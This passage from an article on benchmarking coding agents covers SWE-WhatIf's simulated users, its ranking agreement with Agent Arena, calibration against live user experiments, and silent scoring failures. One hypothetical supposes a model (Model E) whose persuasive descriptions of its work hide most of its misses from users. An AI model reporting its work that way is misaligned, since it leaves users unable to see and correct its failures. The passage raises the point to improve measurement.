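The researchers tested the simulator on 89 sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. At each point where the real user had replied, the simulator wrote its own reply, and a language model rated how similar the two were in content and style. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 out of 100, or about 3.1 on the rating model's 1-to-5 scale. SWE-Together's simulator scored 51.3 and SWE-Interact's 35.0. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, SWE-WhatIf's score fell to 44.9.

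These scores measure how well a simulator reproduces the same session its intent model was built from. A simulated user for a benchmark also has to respond sensibly to an agent that behaves differently from the one in the recording. To test this, the researchers listed the actions each real user had pushed back on, then told one agent to avoid them and another to repeat them. A simulated user that responds to the agent's behavior should usually push back less on the first agent and give it a higher score.

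With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions had a win rate of 66.3%, where 50% would mean no difference. It won on 52 of the 89 tasks and lost on 23. With the other simulators, the win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which chance could explain. This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf's simulated users respond to what agents do, although the agent that repeated the original mistakes still won on about a quarter of the tasks.

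A language model then looked for errors by the simulated users. The table gives the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

| Error by the simulated user | SWE-Interact | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something earlier than the real user did | 53.4% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Asks for work that the real user never requested | 70.2% | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| Lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 3.4% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
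| Leaves out a request that still applies | 23.6% | 35.4% | 21.3% |

SWE-Together's simulator often had no suitable message when an agent took a new path, so it let the agent continue. SWE-WhatIf's simulator intervened more appropriately but made at least one extra request in half of its replays. Each extra request adds to n_sim, so it can lower the score of an agent that did nothing wrong.

The researchers who built SWE-WhatIf also adapted the competing simulators, so the comparison isn't neutral. They ran all the simulators on the same model and removed the SWE-Interact simulated user's ability to inspect files. In a separate test of their own simulator, Wu and colleagues asked four people to pick the real user from pairs of trajectories. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, so the simulator can evidently sound real even if it misses chances to object.

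Sixteen people who use coding agents evaluated SWE-WhatIf. Each supplied one of their own sessions and read replays of it with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

### Agreement with Agent Arena

A benchmark with a convincing simulated user may still rank models differently than real users would. SWE-WhatIf compares its ranking of five models with Agent Arena's, which is based on real people's sessions with coding agents.

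| Model | SWE-WhatIf | Agent Arena | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. With no ties, it equals

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. SWE-WhatIf and Agent Arena order nine of them the same way and differ only on Luna and Kimi K3, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.80. SWE-Together's ranking differs from Agent Arena's on two pairs, which gives 0.60. Tau for DeepSWE, a benchmark with no user, was 0.53.

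The advantage of SWE-WhatIf over SWE-Together therefore rests on a single pair of models. A random ranking of five models has a 4% chance of reaching a tau of 0.80 or more, and a 12% chance of reaching 0.60 or more. The reasoning settings also differ, since SWE-WhatIf ran every model at high effort, while Agent Arena lists Opus 5.5 at high and the others at maximum.

The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on a situation arising during the work, with a score of 86.3 to Opus 5.5's 79.4. On the other 23, such as those where a failed test prompted a new request, Sol scored 63.2 and Opus 85.0. If w is the share of tasks of this second kind, the two models draw level when

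86.3 − 23.1w = 79.4 + 5.6w

which gives w ≈ 24%. The benchmark's share is 40%, so Opus wins overall. If these scores held up, a company whose users rarely raise such requests would be better off with Sol. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact threshold is very uncertain.

### Calibrating a benchmark with live experiments

A company with enough users could find out what a difference in benchmark scores means for them. None of the work above reports a complete calibration, but its methods combine well with the corrections for signals described earlier:

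1. Assign users at random to several models during the same weeks, without telling them which model they have.
2. Audit a random sample of turns for each model to estimate the sensitivity and the false-signal rate, and use these to convert each signal rate into a rate of missed intent.
3. Run the same models, at the same settings, on the benchmark and fit a line that relates offline scores to missed intent.
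4. Use the line to predict the results of models that were not part of the fit, then test those models on users.

Suppose a company tries this with five models, each with a false-signal rate of 2%. Model E's descriptions of its work are so persuasive that users object to only 25% of its misses.

| Model | Offline score | Signal rate | Sensitivity | Missed intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9.6% | 0.40 | 20.0% |
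| B | 45 | 8.8% | 0.40 | 17.9% |
| C | 50 | 8.1% | 0.40 | 16.1% |
| D | 55 | 7.7% | 0.40 | 15.0% |
| E | 60 | 5.0% | 0.25 | 13.0% |

Users react to models A to D in the same way, so the team can convert differences in those models' signal rates directly into differences in missed intent. The signal rates of A and B differ by 0.8 points, which, divided by 0.38, gives a difference of 2.1 points in missed intent. Model E needs its own sensitivity. If the team had used the 0.40 sensitivity of the other models for E, it would have estimated a miss rate of 7.9% instead of 13.0%.

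The line that fits the five models best is

missed intent = 16.4 − 0.34 × (offline score − 50)

in percentage points. Three more points on the benchmark therefore go with about one point less missed intent. For a new model F with an offline score of 65, the line predicts 11.3%. With the wrong figure for model E, the prediction would have been 7.2%.

Suppose users then get model F and the audit finds misses in 15% of turns. The benchmark's prediction was off by 3.7 points. The average of the five earlier models, 16.4%, would have been off by only 1.4, so for this model the benchmark did worse than a guess made without it. This happened even though the correlation among the first five models was almost perfect, at −0.995. Neither that correlation nor one failed prediction is enough to judge the benchmark, so the team should repeat the test with other models.

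Leaving out the newest models gives the most realistic test of the fit, because teams mostly use benchmarks to judge new models, which often score higher than any model in the fit. It is also worth leaving out a whole family at a time, because models from one developer may share training data and behave similarly. A new version of the benchmark needs a new fit.

### Why five or ten models are too few

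The table shows how uncertain a correlation of 0.80 between offline scores and field results would be, using a standard approximation.

| Number of models | 95% interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

With five models, the benchmark could be nearly perfect or unrelated to the field results. With ten, it is probably related to them, but we can't tell whether it is a weak benchmark or a very good one.

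Published correlations can also depend heavily on one or two models. SWE-Together counts a simulated user's corrections, giving softer hints less weight, and across seven models this count correlated at −0.92 with the success rate. The same approximation gives an interval from −0.99 to −0.54. Without the strongest and weakest models, the correlation among the other five is about −0.63. Both measures also come from the same replays, in which the simulated user steps in when the agent goes wrong. The result is consistent with better agents needing less correction, but it doesn't test whether real users' pushback would rank the agents in the same order.

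Errors in the field measurements weaken the evidence further. Suppose the models' true rates of missed intent have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, about the same as in the earlier audit example. The expected correlation with a perfect benchmark is then

√(2² ÷ (2² + 2.5²)) ≈ 0.62

A team could easily discard a good benchmark because its field data were too noisy.

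The team could also keep a useless benchmark. If it compares ten useless benchmarks, unrelated to each other, with field results for five models, there is a 35% chance that at least one will reach a tau of 0.80 by luck. The team should therefore check the benchmark it picks against field results for other models.

Running one model at several settings provides much less evidence than running the same number of separate models, because the results share that model's strengths and weaknesses. LLM Reference counted 58 configurations on CursorBench 4.0, but four of the top eight rows on Cursor's leaderboard for that version are Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of reasoning effort. Comparing models separately on different kinds of work, such as interfaces and databases, would add some information, though the results for one model would still be related.

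### Silent failures in the scoring criteria

More models won't help if the benchmark and the field measure miss the same failures. *SWE-WhatIf* assumes that users accepted any outcome they didn't object to. If the recipe site's owner had never opened the page, her session would have ended with infinite scroll and no complaint, and nothing in it would have led the intent model to require page numbers.

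Suppose a team builds a benchmark from 100 recorded sessions. The original agent missed the user's intent in 20 of them, and users objected in only eight. The criteria include those eight corrections but treat the other 12 wrong results as acceptable. Two new agents succeed wherever the original did, but they correct different mistakes:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Visible misses corrected | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
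| Silent misses corrected | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Benchmark score | 100% | 96% |
| Sessions that still miss the intent | 12% | 4% |

Agent X scores higher although it misses the user's intent three times as often. If the same kinds of mistake draw the same reactions in live use, users will object to four of agent Y's sessions and none of agent X's, so raw field signals would seem to confirm the benchmark. Training on the benchmark would push agents towards X's pattern of mistakes.

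To prevent this, the team needs a field measure that doesn't depend on complaints, which the random audits described earlier can provide. It also needs criteria that come from more than complaints. Reviewers can check sessions that ended without an objection, ask the user what she meant when her request was unclear, and add what they find to the criteria.
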